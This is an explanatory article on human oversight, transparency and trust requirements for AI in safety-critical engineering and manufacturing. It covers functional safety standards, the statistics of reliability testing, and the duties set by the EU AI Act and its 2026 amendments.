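# Human oversight and transparency requirements for AI in safety-critical engineering and manufacturing

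## What do engineers and regulators mean by oversight, transparency and trust?

Human oversight and transparency requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) specify what a company must know about an AI system, and who must be able to control it, before the company relies on it. In safety-critical engineering, where a failure can kill people or wreck equipment, these requirements come from legislators, sector regulators such as aviation authorities, and technical standards bodies. They apply to aircraft, power stations, chemical works, industrial robots and production lines. *Human oversight* means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. *Transparency* means that information is available about how the makers built the system, what it can do and where it fails.

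Regulators and many engineers treat human oversight and transparency as conditions for trusting AI at all. This idea draws heavily on practices that safety engineers developed for ordinary machinery and software, and much of the current disagreement is about how far those practices apply to AI.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers commonly sort it with the Purdue model, which divides a site into levels, from the sensors on a pipe up to the company's business network. The table below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with eight other agencies.

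| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Sensor readings that supply training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one machine or line | A small pre-trained model that spots anomalies inside the controller |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and supervisory systems for one process | A model that warns operators of early signs of equipment trouble |
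| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and stored plant data | A model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company systems | A language model or AI agent that speeds up business workflows |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast or classify. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text, are mostly used in office systems, and CISA and its partners strongly advise against letting them make safety decisions in OT. The consequences of an error depend on how close the model is to the machinery. A wrong maintenance forecast may lead a company to replace a generator part too early, while a wrong command at level 1 moves a valve.

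Hazardous plants also have protection systems, separate from their control systems. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes two main kinds. Trips detect that a process has left its safe limits and return it to a safe state, often by shutting it down. Interlocks block any command from an operator or a computer that could create a hazard. HSE wants both to be independent enough of the control system that a single fault cannot disable control and protection together. Engineers require far more of an AI system used for protection than of one used for control.

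### How engineers earned approval before AI

A safety function is meant to prevent or reduce a risk to people or property. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel with a valve that must open within two seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on the correct operation of control and protection systems, such as the one that opens this valve. The IEC's general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508.

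The engineer also has to state how often the function may fail. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for this. SIL 1 covers risk reduction factors above 10 and up to 100, and each further level multiplies the range by ten, up to 100,000 for SIL 4. The valve in the example must reduce risk by a factor of 150, which puts it in SIL 2. It may fail no more than once in every 150 times the vessel needs it. If the vessel would otherwise burst once every ten years, the valve reduces that to once every 1,500 years.

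HSE applies the same arithmetic to people. Where a safety function needs an operator to act, HSE counts the operator as part of the safety system and assumes that, in a well-designed system, the operator will fail one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it will accept one in a hundred. On the IEC's scale, the first figure falls just short of SIL 1 and the second reaches the top of SIL 1. Under these planning assumptions, a plant that needs SIL 2 cannot achieve it by relying on an operator.

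Engineers can estimate how fast components wear out, but not how often a specification or program will contain mistakes. The only defence against those mistakes is careful work. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents, which traced 44% to the specification and another 20% to changes made after start-up. The sample is small (44% is about 15 incidents), but it explains why approval came to depend so heavily on paperwork.

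Aircraft software has the strictest requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes approval under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, which has five assurance levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, down to E. At level A, the developer must link every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and tests, and must be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement counts as a fault even if it works. Someone other than the person who produced the evidence must review and accept it. A companion standard, DO-330, governs software development tools. When a developer changes such a tool, it loses its approval until an analysis establishes which parts of the old evidence still hold. When only the tool's environment changes,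 the applicant must show that nothing important is different.

In several industries, all this material goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) says a project must at least show that it has met its safety requirements or made up for any shortfall, that those requirements came from a thorough analysis and match the system as built, and that the people in key roles were competent. Work on the case starts at the concept stage, and the ministry expects it to continue through the equipment's service life.

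### Why a trained model fits this badly

A programmer writes the instructions in a conventional program to meet a requirement, so a reviewer can compare the code with the requirement line by line. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, through a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the outputs match the data well enough. A reviewer can inspect every weight but cannot compare them with a requirement in the same way. Zietsman quotes CoDANN II, an aviation study of neural networks, as saying that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

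ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, warns that if the training data leave out an important case, the model will be wrong there. Further training on everyday cases can make this worse, because it shifts the model towards common conditions and away from rare ones, which are often the ones that matter in safety work.

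A model can also become less accurate without any change to its code. This is called model drift, and it happens when operating conditions move away from those in the training data. A changed recipe or a new supplier may be enough to cause it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may weaken its original safety, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Learned AI is at risk of drift because its operating conditions can change. Learning AI itself changes after it is tested, so earlier results may no longer apply.

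Zietsman also objects that AI output is not repeatable, so the same test may give different results. This applies to LLMs, because engineers usually build in some randomness, but much less to a fixed predictive model in a controller, which normally returns the same answer to the same input. The problem with such a model is the missing link to the requirements.

AI differs from ordinary software less sharply than it may seem. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a 2026 keynote, Carnegie Mellon software engineering professor Shaw points out that practitioners seldom prove a program correct and instead work until it is good enough for its purpose. Data can also cause failures in software without machine learning. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers by sending out a flawed configuration file that contained no new code. Shaw considers generative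 AI new because its foundation is statistical, so any assurance about its results can only be a statement of probability. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional aviation assurance up to level C, the middle of five levels, for a few uses such as recognising runway signs. Above that level, the usual verification methods are not sufficient.

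The ISO/IEC report notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It proposes four levels based on how the AI is used. At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. At level B, engineers use AI only while developing such a system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, designers have isolated the AI so well that it has no effect on safety.

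Level C is easy to underrate. The pressure valve in the earlier example fails on one demand in 150. If an AI controller runs the process closer to its limits, so that the same valve has to act every year instead of every ten years, the expected interval between accidents drops from 1,500 years to 150.

The ISO/IEC report also grades the technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, which the British standards body BSI lists as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, would allow class I, but would allow class II only with extra rules from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it offers grades only for the hardware. None of this is in force yet. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page expects the new edition in early 2027. The third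 part of the extra rules, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

### Documentation, traceability, transparency and explainability

Suppose a model raises an alarm about a failing pump bearing. Its *documentation* is the written account of what the developers built, which data and tests they used and what limits they found. *Traceability* is an unbroken record linking a requirement, the data, the model version, the tests and each logged output, so an investigator can later establish which version raised the alarm and on which sensor readings. The supplier is *transparent* if it tells the buyer that the training data came from a single make of pump. The alarm is *explainable* to the degree that a technician can learn what triggered it, such as a vibration at a particular frequency.

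A system can have any of these without the others. A complete log may record outputs that no one can explain, and an explanation of one alarm does not show whether the developers tested the model in winter. CISA and its partners distinguish transparency from explainability in much the same way, and they do not settle whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology.

Other papers use "transparency" more loosely. *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan, 2025) defines it as the extent to which people can understand and explain a system's decisions, which includes explainability. *Ethical Considerations and Trustworthy Industrial AI Systems* (Vermesan, De Luca and colleagues) calls for people to be able to inspect and understand an industrial system's state and actions at any moment. A supplier could meet the first definition with a good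 explanation tool but would have to give live access to the running system to meet the second, so a contract that promises only "transparency" leaves unclear which of these the supplier must provide.

Records also leave out whatever sensors don't detect. Shaw describes a visit to a chemical company that had just built a central control room, which gave it less control than expected. Experienced operators had been catching problems early by noticing a new smell or a change of sound as they walked the plant, and they could no longer do this from the control room. Sensors did not pick up these signs, so they did not appear on the control room's screens and would not have appeared in a model's training data either.

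### Forms of human oversight

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish four ways of dividing control between people and AI in infrastructure. They base these on research literature and standards, not on trials.

Under approval, or "human-in-the-loop", the system cannot act until a person agrees. This is recommended for decisions such as restoring service after an outage, where a mistake could do great harm. Under supervision, or "human-on-the-loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or take over. This is considered suitable for predictive maintenance and steady running. Under "human-in-command", people set the goals, safety limits and escalation rules beforehand, and the AI works within them. Suggested uses are disaster recovery and other crises in which somebody has to answer for hard trade-offs. Finally, some systems operate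 with no routine human involvement. The standard example is balancing load on an electricity grid within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to react. Safety then has to come from the system's design and fallback mechanisms.

A single plant may use several of these forms of oversight at once, or switch between them as conditions change. Sharma and Pursiainen regard the distinction between approval and supervision as crucial. A system that needs approval waits until a person agrees, whereas a supervised system carries on unless a person intervenes. CISA and its partners caution that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Approval adds no protection if the person agrees to everything, even though doing so satisfies the procedure.

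### Trust, trustworthiness and three kinds of condition

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is the system's fitness to be relied on. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) stresses that trustworthiness always depends on the task. For example, a model may be fit to schedule maintenance but not to open a valve. People may trust a system more or less than it deserves. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) connects excessive trust with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. People then follow wrong advice, or miss a danger because the system did not flag it.

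Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) counts trust as appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so a match by luck is not enough. Experimenters therefore vary how good the system is and measure whether users rely on it more or less. They mostly record how often users follow its advice, a behaviour that measures trust only indirectly.

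Some definitions of trustworthiness include transparency. Ahangar and colleagues, for example, define trustworthiness as the degree to which people can rely on a system to operate "transparently, fairly, robustly, and accountably". Under this definition, an opaque system is less trustworthy whatever experiments show. Whether transparency makes a system more trustworthy is an open question only if trustworthiness means nothing more than being safe to rely on.

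The claim that oversight and transparency are a "condition for trust" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. In the legal sense, it means that a company may not sell or use the system without them. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Reading the law is enough to check this kind of claim, but it doesn't establish whether the law makes anyone safer.

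Transparency as an evidential condition means that nobody is justified in relying on a system without records and tests to support that reliance. A badly documented model may work superbly, but the buyer has no good way of knowing. Safety cases rest on this reasoning. Engineers disagree about how much evidence is enough and whether long experience in service could replace an account of the system's inner workings.

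In practice, workers and buyers must be willing to accept an AI system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that people will either blindly accept or completely reject a perfectly safe system that nobody understands. Surveys or adoption figures can test this prediction, which may put too much weight on understanding. Ahangar and colleagues report research in which trust broke down more often because of clashing values and poor communication than because of technical shortcomings, so workers could still refuse a system even if its supplier gave engineers every record they might want.

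## Why would records and human control be needed before an AI system is trusted?

The argument for making records and human control a condition for trust has six steps:

1. Nobody should rely on an AI system in a dangerous job without good grounds for believing that it will rarely fail.
2. Where failures must be very rare, testing alone cannot provide those grounds.
3. Some errors will therefore remain when the system enters service, and people must be able to correct them.
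4. When an error does harm, someone must answer for it.
5. An industry can prevent a repeat only if it can reconstruct what went wrong.
6. Records and human control make all this possible, and nothing else does.

The last step is too strong. Records and human control need separate justifications, because an automatic trip can correct some errors with nobody watching, and a company may need full records of a system that no one supervises.

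### How long would a test have to run?

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours that a system with a rate of λ or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives T = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ hours. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to calculate how far a car must drive in tests.

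The boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for a safety function that works continuously is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one unit running day and night. Demonstrating civil aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ an hour, would take 340,000 years. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that limit would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

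These figures assume that the system never fails during the test. If it does fail, the tester cannot just extend the test, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad system. The engineers may have to modify the system and start again. A test designed from the start to allow one failure would need about 4.7/λ, or 47 million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone with no prior opinion, who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will survive another 1,000. To expect a million hours without failure after such a short test, the observer must have more or less believed before the test that the program would run that long.

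None of this applies to modest requirements. The pressure valve described earlier is allowed to fail on one demand in 150, so by the same formula about 450 realistic demands without a failure would be enough, and a test rig could manage that. In the early 1990s, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 tests without a failure. So the second premise holds for the most demanding safety functions but not for many ordinary ones. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone can pay for. They have never proposed a universal cut-off.

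### What do fleets and simulation change?

Running many copies at once shortens testing, and 10,000 units would accumulate 30 million hours in about four months. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

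Robotaxis now come closer to such a test than anything available in the 1990s. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 14 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures, those hours would show only that the failure rate is below about 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo, so it would need roughly another year and a half to reach 30 million hours, and nearly 300 years to reach the hours needed for the aviation figure.

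Fleet data is much better for measuring common events. An independent study, covered by TechSpot in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over the study's 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200. This is good evidence, and obtaining it didn't require explaining the cars' neural networks. It may not hold in other conditions, because the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, a limitation analysts raised in Quartz (2026).

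Adding up a fleet's hours also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which may be far worse than the one it removes, and that engineers can rule this out only by running the software for a long time again. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, similarly argues that an LLM's reliability figure holds for a stated version, pattern of use and definition of failure, and that a change in any of them can invalidate it. A company that wants credit for its fleet's mileage therefore has to know which version drove which miles, so even a buyer who cares only about performance needs traceability.

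Simulation can shorten testing more for systems that act less often. Butler and Finelli calculated test times for the same one-in-a-billion target, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second. A controller that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing. A system that receives one input an hour would need 32 years, and one that receives an input a month would need 16 days. Simulation therefore suits an emergency valve much better than a flight controller. Someone must also judge whether each output was right, which can take longer than running the test.

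By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini had accepted that cheap computing made enormous simulated tests feasible, but they still worried that the simulator or the automatic judge of the results could be wrong. Developers of self-driving cars often test selected dangerous scenarios instead of random miles. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) object that this practice has no sound rule for when to stop, gives no estimate of the remaining risk and leaves open how far simulated results hold on real roads. It may also find faults that rarely cause failures. In a study of large IBM programs, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in some 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five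 years prevents ten times as many.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests and found that none could fully replace them. One of the more promising methods requires data from inside the system. An emergency braking system rarely brakes for no reason, but it may wrongly predict a collision much more often. If engineers can log those predictions and know what share of them lead to braking, they can estimate how often the system brakes for no reason. Access to internal data can therefore reduce the amount of testing a company needs, although the engineers must also show that the share they measured applies to the current system.

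### Can records fill the gap?

Where testing is not enough, regulators have traditionally asked for evidence of careful development. Such evidence does not show how well the system performs. Littlewood and Strigini sharply criticized this approach in 1993. In their reading, aviation's software rules required a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification".

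They also calculated how much confidence a good track record justifies. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next system will miss its target. Such a record can hardly support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

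*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the functional safety guidance in IEC 61508 acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing. Yet in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that the standard's users still could not agree on what failure rate they could infer from following its recommended practices. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) warns that where engineers can measure software reliability, merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk.

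Process records still have some value as evidence. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini treat careful development and mathematical proof as evidence that a program may contain no faults, rather than evidence that it fails at a particular low rate. This reasoning works best for a small conventional program and helps little with a trained model, because the developers expect some wrong outputs from the start. If so, a record of good practice is weaker evidence for AI than for the software that the practice came from.

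Performance data are records too, and their quality matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They examined the effect of logging the monitor's failures without recording which type occurred. The missing detail made no difference while there were no failures, but it mattered a great deal after one. In one example, an assessor who took the type of failure into account needed about ten trillion further correct decisions to regain confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignored it. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of correct decisions was enough.

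These are calculations under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, not observations of real cars. They still mean that an assessor with a crude log could put a system back into service much too early while believing the analysis was cautious.

People who did not watch an AI system being tested need records of its testing and operation to have good reason to trust it. Records alone are not enough, because even a complete and accurate record may show that the system fails too often or has not been tested for long enough.

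### Reliability without understanding

Several philosophers argue that people can justifiably rely on a system without understanding it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London pointed out that doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. London would rather have developers validate an AI system carefully for a specific use than make it explainable but less accurate.

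In their 2021 paper *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result without seeing how the algorithm reached it. The justification may come from validation tests, a history of successful use and expert knowledge. They add that a result's reliability does not by itself justify acting on it, since ethical questions remain.

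This is a convincing argument against always requiring explainability. It does not count against documentation or traceability, because buyers learn about validation tests and past use from records. Those records must also match the buyer's situation. Zhao explains that two users of the same program can experience different failure rates because one may give it the troublesome inputs more often. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly recommends explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

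The comparison with medicine has limits as well. Unlike aspirin, an AI system can change when its supplier releases an update. A trial with several thousand patients can reveal a harm that affects one in a thousand, but a continuous safety function may have to fail less than once in ten million hours. Direct evidence is not enough to establish reliability at that level, so engineers need other evidence. In mechanical engineering, a well-understood theory can help, because a designer who knows how steel behaves can make a part stronger than its job requires. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for software, which has no obvious equivalent of extra strength. Understanding how a system works would be most valuable for the functions that are hardest to test, but that understanding is difficult to obtain for a neural network.

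### Who or what should correct the remaining errors?

If unknown errors remain after testing, there must be a way to correct them, such as stopping a bad output before it does harm or repairing the system afterwards. A person can stop a bad output only if there is enough time. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, contrasts AI that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system with AI that controls or protects a reactor. Engineers can check a design before using it, but they may not have time to check a control action. In that case, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must contain its failures. The regulators suggest combining AI with the simplest technology that can prevent an unknown failure from causing harm.

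Some errors also can't be seen in any single output. The regulators imagine a model that recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine would then trip more often and put more demands on the reactor's protection system, the same indirect danger as with the pressure valve. An engineer who reviewed the recommendations one at a time might find each one reasonable.

Human checking also helps less with the failure-rate problem than one might hope. Suppose an operator catches nine out of ten dangerous errors, in line with HSE's planning assumption. The AI could then be allowed to fail ten times as often, and testing one unit would take 340 years instead of 3,400. Even nine out of ten is generous, because HSE's assumption concerns people responding within a well-designed system, not people looking for mistakes that no alarm has flagged.

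A person may also add errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways oversight can go wrong: people overlook faulty outputs, introduce their own inaccuracies and biases, or receive responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The second can happen easily. Suppose a model is wrong once in 10,000 outputs, and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors but wrongly overrules one correct output in 1,000. Over 10,000 outputs, the reviewer removes 0.9 of an error on average and adds about ten.

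The reviewer has made matters ten times worse, and the factor would be even larger with a better model. But this result depends on what the reviewer can do when overruling the machine. If the reviewer can only bring it to a safe stop, those ten mistakes would interrupt production but probably not kill anyone. A stop button is therefore easier to justify than letting the reviewer replace the machine's decision. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers make each kind of mistake.

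Writing from an industrial engineering perspective in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) argues that every AI application needs oversight, even a low-risk one, because any system can have flaws or deteriorate. But he asks whether that oversight must always be human, and questions the assumption that human control is less risky than control by an algorithm. A tired or badly trained operator may be less predictable than a program with fixed limits. To decide whether a person, a machine or both should provide oversight, he would compare their speed, reliability, cost and precision.

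That seems right for decisions made during operation, but less convincing for decisions about whether the system should be operating at all. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and may retrain or redesign the system. A program can enforce a temperature limit, but someone has to choose the limit and reconsider it when the plant changes. Human authority to alter or withdraw an AI system is therefore necessary for trusting it over a long period. Human control over each output is useful but not necessary, and it helps only where the person has enough time and is good enough at spotting errors. Neither is sufficient, because people can have full authority over a system without knowing that it is failing.

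### Does someone have to answer for harm?

People can be held responsible for a machine without approving everything it does. Salgado-Criado gives the example of a lift that malfunctions and injures its passengers, in response to the common argument that a person should be in charge because a machine cannot take the blame. The manufacturer, the maintenance company or even the user may be responsible, although nobody decided that the lift should move. Adding a supervisor may even obscure responsibility, if the supervisor becomes a scapegoat for a company's decisions.

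The lift example works partly because lifts have service histories. Without these, an investigator would struggle to tell a manufacturing defect from neglected maintenance. An AI system may involve a data supplier, a model developer, a company that installs it and the plant that uses it, and any of them may have changed something before an accident. Records are therefore needed to assign responsibility fairly, regardless of who is legally liable to pay.

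Answerability is a weaker reason for trust. It gives a company a motive to be careful and gives injured people someone to pursue, but a company can accept full responsibility for a dangerous product. Answerability is therefore useful evidence of the supplier's incentives but provides little evidence of how often the system will fail.

### Can an industry learn from a failure it cannot reconstruct?

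Investigators can examine the fracture in a broken shaft, but a wrong output from an AI model leaves no such physical trace. They can't rerun the model to see what happened unless somebody has kept the inputs and the exact version used.

Successful interventions are even harder to learn from. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no harm follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use data from just before the intervention to simulate what the car would otherwise have done. The result depends on the simulation and may be wrong, but analysts could not run the simulation without the earlier data. The same applies to human overrides. A factory that logs only "operator stopped line" cannot tell from that entry whether the operator caught an error or caused one.

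Keeping records does not guarantee that anyone learns from them. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that two decades of experience with critical software had gone largely undocumented. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. They wanted the industry to find ways around the commercial incentives for secrecy, which suggests that records kept private by one supplier do little to help others.

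An industry can learn about frequent failures by counting them, as the robotaxi studies do. Rare failures provide too few cases to count, so the industry must be able to reconstruct each one to learn from them. Trusting an individual system doesn't always require this. For example, a buyer can reasonably rely on a valve controller that has passed enough realistic tests, even if an eventual failure would be hard to explain.

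### Does disclosure make people trust?

These reasons concern what would justify trust, but disclosure may not make people more willing to trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that greater openness had not obviously increased public trust and could even damage it. Publishing more information does not stop people from deceiving others, and those who expect the public to read everything they write may be less truthful. In her view, deception harms trust more than secrecy does.

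O'Neill's objection is a reason to doubt that transparency will make people more trusting. People still need evidence, because she wanted them to place their trust well, not simply to trust more. But her objection does affect what makes a disclosure useful. A plant manager may learn little from 2,000 pages of development records, and much more from a short statement that this version of the controller passed tests with 450 realistic demands on this type of valve, with the name of an engineer who can answer questions about the tests.

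## What does European law require of AI in machines and infrastructure?

The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to document them, build logging into them and design them so that people can oversee them. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but as of December 2026 its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. It calls the company that supplies a system the *provider* and the company that uses it the *deployer*. A separate law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines and applies from 20 January 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the two laws fit together, so that machinery makers will get most of their AI duties from the Machinery Regulation.

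### Which systems are high-risk?

An industrial AI system can become high-risk because of where a company uses it. Annex III of the AI Act covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. One example would be a system that monitors the pressure in a water main and stops a pump before the main bursts. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, but must document its assessment of the risk and register the system.

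An AI system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that has its own EU safety law, such as a lift or a pressure vessel. Under Article 6(1), this applies if the AI is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an approved outside body (a *notified body*). Annex I of the Act divides the product laws into two sections. The AI Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A, which include lifts and pressure equipment. For products in Section B, which include aircraft and now machinery, the duties have to come from the product's own law.

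The check is lighter for infrastructure. The supplier of the water-main system assesses its own compliance, without a notified body, even though a burst main may endanger more people than a faulty lift.

### What must the provider do?

*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the whole Act with the July changes marked. Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. For the water-main system, the file would have to explain what the model optimises for, where the training data came from, how they were labelled and cleaned, and which design choices the developers made and why. It must also contain test results with dated and signed reports, and an assessment of what human oversight the system needs. Article 18 requires the provider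 to keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market.

Changes reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allow smaller providers to use a simplified form for this file but leave the underlying safety requirements the same.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations, spot changes that might call for a new assessment, and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. For an industrial system, it does not state whether the log must include the sensor readings, the model version or the operator's response. A log could therefore satisfy the general wording but not let an investigator reconstruct an accident. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six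 months.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could create a risk, and how to collect and interpret the logs. They must include information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", so the Act does not ban a model whose individual outputs nobody can explain.

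Human oversight comes under Article 14. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
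- stop the system in a safe state.

The provider may build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output of an industrial system, so a company can choose supervision if the risk allows it. The article also sets no success rate for the overseer, so a provider can comply without estimating how many errors a real operator would catch. HSE's planning assumption, by contrast, gives a numerical chance that an operator will fail.

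Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system, with named responsibilities and procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and record-keeping. It must also cover the period after the sale, when Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the AI system's performance and Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the authorities. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

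### What must the deployer do?

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties in full. The water company must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. This could matter after the company extends its pipe network, when the pressure readings might no longer resemble those in the tests.

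The company must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer that introduces a high-risk system at work must first inform the affected workers and their representatives.

These duties address some of the weaknesses in human oversight that Gaube and colleagues identified. For example, a deployer that appointed an overseer without authority would breach Article 26. But the article leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources, and sets no minimum number of overseers or maximum number of screens per person.

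Article 4 sets a more general duty on AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to work with AI. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of it. Since July 2026, they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. Article 26 still requires the people overseeing the water-main system to be competent. The weaker duty matters more for systems that are not high-risk, such as a model that schedules routine maintenance.

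### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that many national authorities and assessment arrangements were not ready.

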